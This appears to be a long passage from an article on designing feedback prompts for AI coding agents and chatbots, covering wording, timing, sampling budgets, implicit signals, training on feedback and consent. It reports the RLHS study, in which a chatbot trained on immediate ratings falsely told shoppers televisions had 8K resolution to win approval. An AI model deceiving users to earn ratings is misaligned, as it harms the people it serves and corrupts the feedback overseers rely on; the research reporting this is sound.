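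"Too early to tell" is for people who haven't checked the work, and there may be many of them. One of Sharma and colleagues' interviewees described their review of AI output as "more of a gut check". Suppose that 100 developers answer, but only 60 have run the code, and 36 of those found the task done. Without that option, the other 40 have to guess, and perhaps 34 of them press "Done" because the agent reported success. The score is then 70%. If those 40 press "Too early to tell" and the company leaves them out, the score is 36/60, or 60%. This could be too low, because people may be more likely to check work that looks suspicious, but it is based only on people who ran the code.

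The fourth option, "Too early to tell", will also attract some closing answers because it commits the user to nothing. These do less harm than closing answers on "Done", which raise the score, because "Too early to tell" answers are left out of it. The company should report the option's share next to the score, because a large share means the score covers only a minority of tasks.

The software can show a follow-up after any of the four answers, once it has saved the first click. For "Partly done" and "Not done", the follow-up might offer "Doesn't run", "Broke something else", "Missed part of the request", "Changed things I didn't ask for" and "Other", with a small text box. "Done" should lead to a list of the same length about what went well, and "Too early to tell" should lead to a text box. The follow-up should be optional, and the user should be able to keep working without closing it.

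The final version takes about 3.3 seconds longer to read than the original, which could lead more users to pick an answer just to close the prompt. It might also save time, because users no longer have to work out what the question means. A company can find out which effect is larger by randomly assigning users to the old or new wording and checking which wording's answers better distinguish crashed sessions from normal ones. If the new wording doesn't do better, it isn't worth the extra reading time.

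## Deciding when to ask, how often, and how people can decline

Good wording only helps if people read the question, and whether they do depends largely on what they are doing when it appears. Designers also have to decide where to put the prompt, when to show it, how often to show it to each user, and how people can dismiss it.

### Blocking the work or sitting beside it

A feedback prompt can block the work until the user responds, sit beside the work, or wait until the user opens it, as thumbs buttons and "Send feedback" menus do. A blocking prompt probably gets more clicks, as cookie notices did when they covered important content, but many of the extra ratings will come from people who just want to close the prompt. A prompt beside the work should get fewer ratings, with a smaller share given just to close it. Anthropic uses this form for surveys that its business customers write for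 their own staff. These surveys appear as a small card and never interrupt a running task.

Blocking makes sense when the software can't safely continue without an answer, such as when an agent needs permission to delete files, but no rating is that urgent. If rating prompts look like permission requests, users may also get into the habit of clicking through both.

### Choosing the moment

People have the least attention to spare in the middle of a task. *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025) used simulated participants to repeat earlier user studies. In one, about when a voice assistant should start a conversation, both real and simulated participants were reluctant to respond while concentrating on something like studying. A mid-task prompt also comes too early for anyone to say whether the task succeeded.

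It is better to ask at a natural break in the user's work, but the moment the agent finishes may not be one. In Claude Code, Anthropic's business surveys appear after the agent has finished responding, which is when the developer starts reading what it did. That timing hardly matters for a survey about the past few months, but it is too early to ask "Is it done?" A coding tool could wait to ask that until the developer has run the changed code.

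The event that triggers the prompt should be about as common in failed sessions as in successful ones. If the prompt appears when developers save finished code to the project's history, it will miss most sessions in which the agent produced nothing worth saving. Asking at the end of a session can cause the same problem. Suppose 70 out of 100 sessions succeed, and users exit normally after 90% of the successes but only 40% of the failures, because frustrated people shut the window. A prompt on exit then appears after 63 successes and 12 failures, so the score is 84% instead of 70%, even if everyone rates accurately.

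A time limit reduces this error. The tool could show the prompt once the developer has run the code, or after ten minutes if they haven't. If they have left by then, it can show the prompt when they return, or the company can send a question days later. Evaluators should also compare the sessions that got a prompt with all sessions, using data the software already records, such as crashes and session length.

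Questions about the product as a whole can wait longer. Amazon's *Gathering feedback* (2023) advises developers for its voice assistant Alexa to ask for feedback only occasionally, and suggests asking about overall satisfaction after repeated use.

### How often to ask

Infrequent feedback questions seem to do little harm. *When a Voice Assistant Asks for Feedback* (Deng and Murari, 2021) reports an A/B test with 50,000 customers of a voice assistant. One group heard questions such as "Did that answer your question?" after requests, at a rate below 1%, and the other group heard none. Over periods of three, six and eight weeks, the groups differed by less than 0.4% in how much they used the assistant, whether they came back the next day, and how often they complained unprompted.

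At such a low rate, many customers in the first group may have heard no question, which would dilute any effect. If a tenth of them heard one and then used the assistant 2% less, the group's average would fall by only 0.2%. The test therefore supports asking rarely, but it can't show how people react to frequent prompts.

Deng and Murari also studied a month of logs, with more than 34,000 utterances from customers who had heard feedback questions. Response rates rose with the number of questions per week until about three for the lightest users and above five for the heaviest, then fell. People also responded somewhat less at night and on weekends. The researchers adjusted for the type of request, the device and how much people used the assistant, but nobody had randomised the number of questions. They suggest that repetition helps people learn how to answer. It may also teach them that a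 quick "yes" ends the exchange, so a higher response rate doesn't mean better answers.

One pop-up prompt per user per week is a sensible upper limit. Microsoft's cool-down experiment offers some support for this limit, although the cookie-banner experiment found no effect of frequency on people's choices. Most large products can ask much less often.

### A sampling budget

The number of prompts a company needs depends on how many people respond and how many of the ratings are closing answers. Let n be the number of considered answers it wants, q the share of prompts that get a rating, and d the share of ratings that are closing answers. It then has to show

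n / (q × (1 − d)) prompts.

A sample of 1,000 considered answers gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If 15% of prompts get a rating, as in an early version of Microsoft's meeting survey, and users give 30% of those ratings just to close the prompt (an invented figure), a company needs 1,000 / (0.15 × 0.7), or about 9,500 prompts. If each user gets at most one prompt per week, the company can collect the sample in one week by prompting 9,500 users, or in four weeks by prompting 2,400 users each week.

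| Response rate | Users to ask, one week | Users to ask weekly, four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 71,400 | 17,900 |
| 5% | 28,600 | 7,100 |
| 15% | 9,500 | 2,400 |
| 40% | 3,600 | 900 |

A company should measure its own response rate in a small pilot, because rates vary widely. *The CAT Effect* (Chounta and Nolte, 2022) cites surveys with rates from under 1% to more than 60%. In their own experiment, Chounta and Nolte got more responses when the invitation included touches such as the recipient's first name or a picture of the surveyor's cat.

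The four-week plan needs fewer users, but the same people may answer several times, and each person's ratings will tend to be alike. In the extreme case, the 1,000 answers come from 250 people who each answered four times. If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, those answers provide only as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 3 × 0.3), or about 526, independent ones.

A product with a million weekly users can show 9,500 prompts a week by asking fewer than 1% of its users, so each user would see a prompt about once every two years.

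The company also has to decide whether to sample users or sessions. If prompts appear in 5% of sessions with no limit per user, someone with 5 sessions a week has a 23% chance of seeing at least one that week, and someone with 50 has a 92% chance. A cap of one prompt per user makes this more even, but it moves the score away from the success rate across all sessions and toward the average user's success rate. These can differ widely. If 900 light users each have 2 sessions a week and succeed in 90% of them, and 100 heavy users each have 30 and succeed in 60%, the average user's success rate is 87%, but only 71% of all sessions succeed. To estimate the rate across sessions from one answer per user, the company has to weight each answer by that user's number of sessions.

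A cool-down period can also over-sample certain sessions. If the trigger rate is high, the prompt will appear in the first session after the cool-down ends, so someone who first saw it on a Monday morning may keep seeing it on Monday mornings. Choosing a random day for each user avoids this.

If 85% of the people asked give no rating and 60% of those who do are satisfied, the satisfied share of everyone asked could be anywhere from 9% to 94%, however large the sample.

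### Making it easy to decline

Dismissing a prompt should take no more time or effort than giving the quickest rating. The dismiss button should be as large as the rating buttons and sit next to them, with a clear label such as "Skip". The prompt should close as soon as someone presses it, without asking for a reason.

The software should record a dismissal as no answer. Suppose a prompt appears 1,000 times and gets 60 good ratings, 40 bad ones and 500 dismissals, while 400 people ignore it. Of the people who rated, 60% were satisfied. Counting dismissals as good raises the score to 560 / 600, or 93%. Counting each one as neutral, worth half a good rating, gives 310 / 600, or 52%, and makes the score much less sensitive to changes in users' opinions. If 10 of the bad ratings became good, it would rise by less than 2 points, compared with 10 points among raters alone.

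The company should still count dismissals, time-outs and ignored prompts separately. Anthropic's results page for business surveys lists the number of surveys shown, the response rate and the answers.

#### What happens when people can't skip a question

Some designers give people no way to decline a question, in order to get more answers. Survey researchers call this forced answering. Décieux, Mergener and colleagues (2015), in *Implementation of the forced answering option within online surveys*, tested it on 625 students at two German universities. They randomly assigned the students to one of three versions of a survey with about 100 items on relationships and sex. In the first, students could leave questions blank but weren't told they could. In the second, students who skipped a question saw an error page telling them to answer it. The third also required answers but offered options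 such as "I don't want to answer".

| | Free to skip | Forced | Forced, with an option to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned the survey | 13.7% | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Failed an attention check | 12.5% | 9.5% | 11.6% |
| Admitted to dishonest answers | 20.7% | 24.3% | 13.0% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless conclude that forced answering drives people away, because 35% of those who tried to skip a question and saw the error page gave up, compared with 9% of those who were free to skip or never tried. But this comparison isn't randomised, because it separates the 80 people in the forced version who tried to skip from the other 125, of whom only about one gave up. Those 80 might have been more likely to quit in any version. The randomised comparison of 13.7% with 14.1% gives no sign that forcing answers made people leave.

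The third row is more relevant to feedback prompts. The fewest people admitted to dishonest answers when they could see a way to decline, while being free to skip without being told so seemed to help much less. This is only suggestive because it relies on self-reports and excludes people who quit before reaching the question. People left only slightly more items unanswered with the visible option, an average of 1.7 compared with 1.3 in the free version. However, Décieux and colleagues cite research in which such an option often made answers less reliable.

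Other studies found that forced answering makes people quit. *Forced-response in online surveys* (Stieger, Reips and Voracek, 2007) reports a quasi-experiment at the University of Vienna in which 64.1% of people in the forced group dropped out, compared with 18.6% of the others. *The Impact of Forced Answering and Reactance on Answering Behavior* (Sischka, Décieux and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which forced answering increased dropout and shortened answers to open questions. Its analysis attributes this to reactance, the resentment people feel when they lose a freedom. Experiments with survey panels found no effect on dropout, perhaps because panel members earn rewards for finishing.

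Developers can't quit a blocking pop-up the way students can quit a survey, so a company that forces answers may see a high response rate without seeing that developers resent the pop-up.

#### Time-outs

A prompt that disappears by itself lets people decline without doing anything. In Deng and Murari's study, customers could say nothing, and the researchers counted silence as a non-response, along with "stop" and irrelevant replies.

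The prompt's time limit has to be long enough for people who are undecided. If a considered answer takes 15 seconds, a 10-second limit will mostly collect quick answers from people who were sure or didn't think. Thirty seconds, as in Microsoft's survey, is more reasonable, though people who use screen readers may need longer. The countdown should run only while the window is active and pause when the pointer is over the prompt. Otherwise the prompt could vanish just as the user clicks, and the click would land on whatever was underneath.

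#### Permanent opt-out

People who never want to rate anything should be able to say so once, in the prompt itself. Claude Code users can turn its survey off, but they have to know the name of a setting. According to Anthropic's documentation, the survey also stays off for users who have set a general do-not-track option, so they don't have to decline again.

An opt-out removes people from the sample who are probably more irritated than average. If many of them are also dissatisfied with the product, the score will rise as they opt out. The company should therefore report the share of users who have opted out and keep a feedback button available to them.

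#### Keys that people press by accident

Keyboard shortcuts make a prompt faster to close, but they can produce accidental ratings. Some Claude Code users submitted a rating by typing a digit at the start or end of an instruction. Numbered lists usually start with 1, so if 1 is the worst rating, these accidents lower the score.

If a feedback prompt closes with Escape, people who press the key twice could accidentally delete what they were writing. In *Hitting Esc should not wipe out a drafted prompt*, a Cursor user, lyftemployee, described pressing Escape twice by reflex to close a search window that had opened by accident. The second press deleted an instruction that had taken ten minutes to write. The software could prevent this by ignoring a second press just after the feedback prompt closes.

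The safest design leaves the keyboard focus where the user is typing and accepts shortcuts only after the user has deliberately moved to the prompt. The software should also ignore keys pressed in the first half second after the prompt appears, before the user can have read the question, and offer an "Undo" after each rating.

### The case for asking everyone

Because of these problems, a company might prefer to wait for people to rate on their own. This avoids ratings given only to close a pop-up, but most unprompted ratings come from people with strong views. *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews* analysed more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that people with extreme experiences are more likely to write a review. It identifies this as the main reason very high and very low ratings are so common.

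Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, measured how much asking helps. A hotel group sent guests a private satisfaction survey, then asked a random quarter of those who completed it to post a public review. Karaman could therefore see the private ratings of 389,789 guests, whether or not they wrote a review. Her model's estimates imply roughly these chances of writing one:

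| Private rating out of 10 | Without being asked | When asked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 7 | 0.23% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 60% |

Without a request, the angriest guests were more than six times as likely to write a review as guests who gave a 7. When the hotel group asked, they were only 1.6 times as likely. To compare the overall distributions, Karaman used the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

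Σ aₛ log(aₛ / bₛ),

where aₛ is the share of all surveyed guests who gave private rating s, and bₛ is the share among those who wrote reviews. It is zero when the two distributions match. It was 0.078 for unprompted reviewers and 0.016 for those who had been asked, so asking removed most of the mismatch.

This is strong evidence that asking brings in people with moderate views, but the response rates won't apply to a pop-up. Only about 2% of guests completed the original survey, and people who have just agreed to one request are more likely to agree to another. The request also led straight to the review form, while other guests had to find it themselves. Asking didn't make the average more accurate, because prompted and unprompted reviews overstated guests' private ratings by the same amount.

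Studies in other settings found similar results. *Understanding and overcoming biases in online review systems* found that email invitations from online retailers made reviews more representative. Marinescu, Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews*, found that ratings were distributed differently when people on the employer review site Glassdoor had an incentive to write. The later version, *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Employer Reviews*, found that the incentivised ratings were less extreme.

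But people with moderate views also have the least reason to think about a pop-up, so a request that gets them to respond will also bring in answers given only to close it. Sterner (2026), in *Biases in online reputation systems*, reviewed research on online ratings and found that fixing one bias often makes another worse. For example, collecting more ratings reduces random noise but can increase a systematic error.

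Unprompted ratings may still be better for detecting changes in satisfaction. If a product's share of satisfied users rises from 80% to 85%, and dissatisfied users are four times as likely to leave an unprompted rating, the share of good ratings rises from 50% to 59%. With a pop-up, dissatisfied users might be only 1.5 times as likely to give a considered answer. If 30% of all pop-up ratings are given just to close it, and 90% of those are good, the share of good ratings rises from 78% to 82%. The pop-up is much closer to the true level, but detecting the change reliably takes about 1,260 pop-up ratings in each period, before and after, compared with about 520 unprompted ones. This comparison assumes that dissatisfied users stay equally eager to complain, which a single angry forum thread could quickly change.

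A company can use both kinds of rating, as long as it keeps them in separate scores.

| Purpose | Form | Moment | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how often users met their goals | Card beside the work | After the user has had time to check the result | Random users, at most once a week |
| Compare two versions | The same card in both | The same event in both, unrelated to success | Once per user during the test |
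| Notice a sudden fault | Thumbs, plus a card for a small random sample | Thumbs at any time, card after a task | New random users every day, with a long cool-down |
| Find out what went wrong | Thumbs with an optional comment | Whenever the user chooses | No limit, since the user starts it |
| Measure overall satisfaction | Short survey on a card | Between tasks, after repeated use | Once or twice a year |

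## Judging satisfaction from what users do

People who never answer a feedback prompt still leave implicit feedback. They rephrase requests, correct the agent, give up, keep or delete its work, and come back the next day or don't. These actions are hard to interpret because people also do them for reasons unrelated to how satisfied they are.

### Five kinds of behaviour

Rephrasing a question usually suggests that the first answer failed, but users also rephrase because a good answer helped them see what they wanted to ask.

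Corrections are more informative, because users often say what was wrong. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers used coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work in 50.2% of their prompts. Yet an AI model that rated all the sessions for success gave 87.5% of them at least 50 out of 100, and human annotators gave similar ratings to a sample of 100 sessions. Correcting the agent seems to be a normal part of successful work, so counting corrections would make many good sessions look like failures.

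Kept edits are only a rough sign of acceptable work. In Baumann and colleagues' data, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into the users' commits, the saved versions of a project. The figure was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the committed code, and 55.9% where the developer wrote some of it too. An automated scanner also found more new security vulnerabilities in the first group's commits, 0.47 per 1,000 lines compared with 0.15 in the second's. The researchers suggest that users may have kept more because they checked less, which fits the vulnerability results better than the possibility that agents did better work when left alone.

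How a company counts what users keep also matters. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that code written by agents under human supervision lasted longer than human code, mostly because of GitHub Copilot. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers defined survival by the code's syntax and counted each line once.

Abandonment can mean that the user gave up. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 complaints in logs from a Chinese AI assistant. More than 83% of the conversations ended immediately after the assistant responded badly to the complaint. The paper gives no figure for good responses, so some of these users might have left anyway. Users also leave because they have what they came for, and in the logs this can look the same as giving up.

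Abandoned sessions may be missing from the data. Baumann and colleagues studied sessions linked to commits, and a developer who gives up may never commit anything. The average success rating was 73.2, but the researchers calculate that it would fall to 65.9 if abandoned sessions rated zero made up 10% of all sessions.

Return visits show whether people find a product worth using overall. They come too late to show which session went wrong, and people also return to tools they dislike when their employer has paid for them.

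### Sentiment in developers' prompts

The words people type can reveal more than the fact that they typed something. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, started from the idea that a developer's message often contains both the next instruction and a reaction to the previous answer. Their method has five steps:

1. They took nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used the chat assistant in the company's internal code editor. These contained about 36,000 user messages in 6,300 conversations.
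2. They discarded the first message of each conversation, which can't be a reaction to anything. About 29,900 messages remained.
3. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, placed each message on a five-point scale from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive".
4. Developers often paste in error logs, which the model tended to mistake for negative sentiment. For each message that it had classed as negative, a second instruction told a model to separate the developer's own words from the log. The researchers then repeated the classification on those words alone.
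5. They converted the five categories to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and averaged them over each conversation.

The fourth step removes false signs of anger, but it probably also removes some signs of failure. For example, when a developer pastes in a new error without comment, the last suggestion may not have worked.

The method detected negative sentiment in about 7% of all messages and positive sentiment in about 1%. Developers used the thumbs buttons on only 0.6% of turns, so the method gave the researchers about 13 times as many reactions to study.

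To check the labels, two of the researchers read 50 messages from each category. The software's label matched theirs for 75% of the messages overall, with 85% for negative messages, 75% for neutral ones and 69% for positive ones. The figure for neutral messages matters most because there were about 27,000 of them. If the researchers sampled by the software's label and a quarter of the neutral labels were wrong, the software missed about 6,800 reactions, more than twice the roughly 2,900 it found. This is plausible, since "use the other library" is a correction but contains no emotion.

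The method is therefore better at finding sessions worth reading than at estimating how many users are satisfied. Nam and colleagues recommend it mainly for finding those sessions.

They also tested whether sentiment was related to later use by comparing each developer's average sentiment over four weeks with whether that person made even one request to the assistant in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, which means sentiment accounted for only about 2% of the variation in who returned. The true link may be somewhat stronger, because the sample left out people with ten or fewer requests, some of whom had probably tried the assistant and given up.

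### Repeats, rephrasings and skims

Hong and colleagues used simpler rules, which they developed by looking at what users did around the time they pressed "dislike". In 40,000 sessions they found:

| Signal | How the software finds it | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Wording very similar to the previous request | 10,337 |
| Rephrase | Wording similar to the previous request | 4,773 |
| Skim | The next message comes very soon after a response | 756 |
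| Complain | Set phrases that express dissatisfaction | 199 |
| Dismiss | Set phrases that brush the response aside | 187 |
| Dislike | The user presses the button | 65 |

An AI model then checked the matches for the first five signals. Together they outnumber the explicit dislikes by 250 to 1. ("Dismiss" here is a message to the assistant, unlike the dismissal of a feedback prompt.)

Repeats and rephrasings make up 93% of the implicit signals, so the total depends almost entirely on how similar wording is interpreted. The assistant also offers casual chat and role-play, where someone who asks for another joke in the same words may have liked the first one. Someone who uses the same instruction to translate ten sentences will also send very similar requests. The AI check should catch some of these cases, but the researchers don't report how many it removed.

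The rule for a skim uses the time t in seconds until the user's next message and the length L of the response:

t / L < 0.15 and t < 30.

If L is in characters, the first condition matters only for responses shorter than 200 characters, since 0.15 × 200 = 30. Responses in the benchmark average about 750 to 840 characters, so for most of them the rule depends only on whether the user wrote back within 30 seconds. A user who found the one fact they needed in the first line would also write back that quickly.

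Human judges could partly infer the labels derived from the feedback signals. Three people with customer service experience each judged 50 cases, half good and half bad, and matched the labels 66% to 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

A company might instead have an AI model read whole conversations and estimate satisfaction. Hong and colleagues tested 26 models this way and found them all too optimistic. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89.1% of the good cases but only 61.5% of the bad ones. DeepSeek V3 recognised 99.7% of the good cases and 11.6% of the bad ones. If the true share of satisfied users fell from 70% to 50%, Claude's estimate would fall from 74% to 64%, and DeepSeek's from 96% to 94%. A model that rates almost every case as good makes changes in satisfaction hard to see, as closing answers do, so a company should test its AI judge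 on cases that it knows went badly.

### Users who never complain

Most of these methods work only when the user reacts. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had AI models label 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT chats that people shared in return for free access. The models found a failure in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of those, the user gave no open sign that anything was wrong. Some had accepted a confident but false answer, and many left.

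The 79% is partly due to short conversations. In 63% of them, the user sent only one message and so never had a chance to complain in the chat. In longer conversations, about half of the failures were invisible. The researchers also gave 2,000 of the single messages to newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, which is encouraging. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that was almost inevitable because no user saw the new answers.

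Complaints also come disproportionately from skilled users. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), by the same researchers, compared conversations by how skilfully the person used AI. The most fluent users had failures in 64% of their conversations, and 59% of those failures were visible. For the least fluent, the figures were 24% and 12%. Visible failures therefore occurred in about 38% of the most fluent users' conversations and 3% of the least fluent users'. Counting only visible failures makes the most fluent users' failure rate look 13 times as high, when it was 2.7 times as high and they attempted harder tasks.

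Part of this pattern is circular, because the model labelled people as fluent partly for questioning and refining the answers. Still, a company that fixes whatever users complain about will mostly serve people who already know how to complain. A feedback prompt shown to randomly chosen users can reach users who don't complain, but it won't reveal a false answer that the user believes.

### Can a model learn from this feedback?

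Companies want to use implicit feedback to improve models as well as measure satisfaction, and Cursor already trains on its users' behaviour. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) lists several methods for turning chat logs into training data and describes the feedback in them as often "implicit, composite, and noisy". Researchers disagree about whether training on this feedback helps.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested this with conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, which comes from Chatbot Arena. They took answers that users had reacted to negatively and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new ones. It wrote one set from the user's request alone and another set from the request, the original answer and the user's reaction. The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set and used GPT-4 to score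 them on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions written by researchers, and WildBench, which has longer requests from real users.

| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, without → with feedback | WildBench, without → with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
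| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the feedback raised scores in three of the four cases on MT-Bench and lowered them in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that training on complaints may teach a model to guess at unspoken wishes instead of following the instructions.

They also found that some users praised a model for answering requests it should have refused, so rewarding praised answers could make a model less safe. Feedback was hard to detect automatically. In conversations the researchers had labelled in full, their detector found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback.

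Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the usual way of judging the answers hides the benefit of feedback. They had a large and a small model revise faulty answers, with and without the user's feedback. An AI judge that could see the feedback then decided whether each revision had fixed the issue. In 1,000 cases from real conversations, feedback raised the share of issues fixed from 70% to 89% for the large model, and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

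Next, the judge compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. For the large model, it preferred the revision made without feedback in 55.4% of cases and the one made with feedback in 32.5%. Even when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the issue, the judge picked it just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

The results on real conversations depend on the first judgement, whether a revision fixed the issue, and people often disagreed with the AI judge about that. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

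κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the two agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On 63 real cases, kappa was 0.24. If the person and the judge each called 70% of revisions fixed, for example, they would agree on 58% by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean that they actually agreed on about 68%.

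Random errors by the judge wouldn't explain the gains, because they would make the difference between the two kinds of revision look smaller. But the errors may well favour the revisions written by a model that had seen the user's feedback, because the judge checked every revision against that feedback. A revision that echoes the user's complaint could pass this check without solving the problem. The same judge decided which cases to include, so the 34% and 54% are doubtful for the same reason.

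The evidence is better for errors the researchers introduced themselves, such as swapping a cause and its effect or leaving out an essential step. They knew what was wrong with these answers, and kappa was 0.81. Feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%. In the 205 cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the error, the AI judge preferred that revision just 54.6% of the time. This is good evidence that an AI judge can overlook a real correction. A company that relies on one could wrongly conclude that its users' feedback is useless.

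Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results don't overturn those of Liu and colleagues. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise single answers and didn't train any, so they haven't shown that feedback improves a model's answers to other people. Liu and colleagues also ran a comparison in which the automated scorer saw the feedback, and on LMSYS it preferred the answers that used the feedback in only 48% of cases. Feedback probably helps a model repair the answer it refers to, but the benefit of training on feedback remains uncertain.

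In the experiments with planted errors, telling the small model only that its answer was wrong raised the share of errors fixed by about 10 percentage points, while telling it how to fix the answer raised the share by about 32. A thumbs-down is closer to the first kind of feedback, which is a good reason to offer an optional comment box.

### Consent and privacy

People can decline to answer a feedback prompt, but they usually can't tell when a company is drawing conclusions from their behaviour, and they can't opt out unless the company lets them.

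Claude Code, for example, searches users' messages for swearing and phrases such as "this sucks", and records a match as negative. A developer discovered this after the tool's source code leaked, according to Tangermann in *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users’ Vulgar Language*. Boris Cherny, the engineer who had explained the tool's survey, confirmed that the team uses this as one signal of whether people are having a good experience, and that it appears on a dashboard. A match may not reflect dissatisfaction with Claude Code, because developers also swear at their own bugs.

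A yes-or-no flag reveals much less than a transcript, so the loss of privacy may be small. Consent is the bigger problem, since many users learned about the flag only from the leak. Someone who had turned off the survey could reasonably have thought they were no longer giving feedback. The journalist Deni Ellis Béchard also warns that companies can reuse a signal collected for one purpose elsewhere in a product, in ways users don't expect.

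Sentiment analysis like Google's needs more access, because a model has to read users' messages, which can contain unreleased code or, in a general chatbot, details of someone's health or marriage. Google was studying its own employees' use of an internal tool, and a company with public customers shouldn't assume it has the same freedom to read messages.

Hong and colleagues used logs only from people who had joined an opt-in programme, and removed identifying details. The developers in Baumann and colleagues' study had chosen to install a tool that logs their sessions. Asking people to opt in is the right way to get consent, but it brings back nonresponse bias. Baumann and colleagues describe their developers as early adopters who may not represent other users. Implicit feedback is appealing in large part because it covers everyone, and a company that asks permission loses some of that coverage.

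A reasonable compromise is to compute simple signals on the user's device and send only the totals. The company should describe these signals next to the survey setting and let users turn off both the signals and the survey with one switch. It should ask for separate permission before anyone, human or AI, reads users' messages to judge satisfaction.

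## Checking ratings against what users wanted to achieve

People can answer a feedback prompt carefully and honestly and still be wrong about whether they reached their goal. Removing every answer that people gave just to close the prompt doesn't correct these mistakes.

- Some people can't see the outcome yet. A shopper rates a chatbot that promised them a television with 8K resolution, and the television hasn't arrived.
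- Others can see the outcome but misjudge it. A developer believes that an AI tool saved time on a task that took longer with it.
- Others like help that doesn't serve them. Someone enjoys getting word-for-word messages to send to a partner, and later feels that the messages weren't really theirs.

### Ratings before and after people learn the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the shopping case as an experiment. They trained two versions of a small chatbot to advise shoppers, using feedback from a larger model that played the shoppers. The larger model gave feedback to one version right after each conversation, and to the other only after learning whether the chosen product met the shopper's requirement.

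The researchers then recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned each to one of the two versions. Participants saw a list of products with hidden features and received a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers then chose whether to keep the product or return it.

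The researchers also scored each decision. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,000 for a television when the cheapest suitable one cost $800 scored 0.8.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
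|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Decision score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

If the company chose between these chatbots by their immediate ratings, it would release the worse one. With the spread that Liang and colleagues report, and the same significance level and power as in the earlier A/B test examples, detecting the immediate difference of 0.05 would take about 6,200 ratings per version, while detecting the later difference of 1.06 would take about 25.

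An immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, and the chatbot has just influenced that expectation. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the buyer and an unsuitable one −1. If the chatbot convinces the buyer that the chance of 8K is 95%, the purchase seems to be worth

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90,

although the television has no 8K and the purchase is really worth −1. An honest chatbot would have told the buyer that nothing in the shop was suitable, and the buyer would have left with 0. In an example the researchers give, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K, while the other truthfully told the shopper that none did.

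Random assignment makes this good evidence that immediate ratings can hide a large difference. The size of the difference won't carry over to other products, because participants spent no money of their own, the researchers chose the requirements, and the study used only ten shopping scenarios.

Ratings also change outside invented shops. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) compared people who set goals with a chatbot, people who used a written questionnaire, and a control group. Right afterwards, the chatbot scored 0.86 standard deviations above the control group on how likely people were to recommend it. Two weeks later, the lead had fallen to 0.32. A company that asked only on the first day would have overestimated the chatbot's lasting advantage.

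In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed people's ordinary use of chatbots with a browser extension called BITE. It prompted users to rate conversations about topics such as shopping, travel or homework after they ended. When a user later opened an email on the same topic with similar wording, BITE displayed the old conversation and prompted them to rate it again. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

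Participants changed their trust rating for the answer in 40 of the 71 cases, lowering it in 32 of those. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that the employer had repealed it. The study is a useful model for a follow-up prompt but weak evidence about how often people change their minds. Trust was the only one of five qualities with a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

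### When people misjudge the result

Waiting won't help if people never notice they were wrong. The clearest example comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, a virtual coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI tools, and the developer recorded how long the task took.

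Before the tasks, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, according to the times they recorded.

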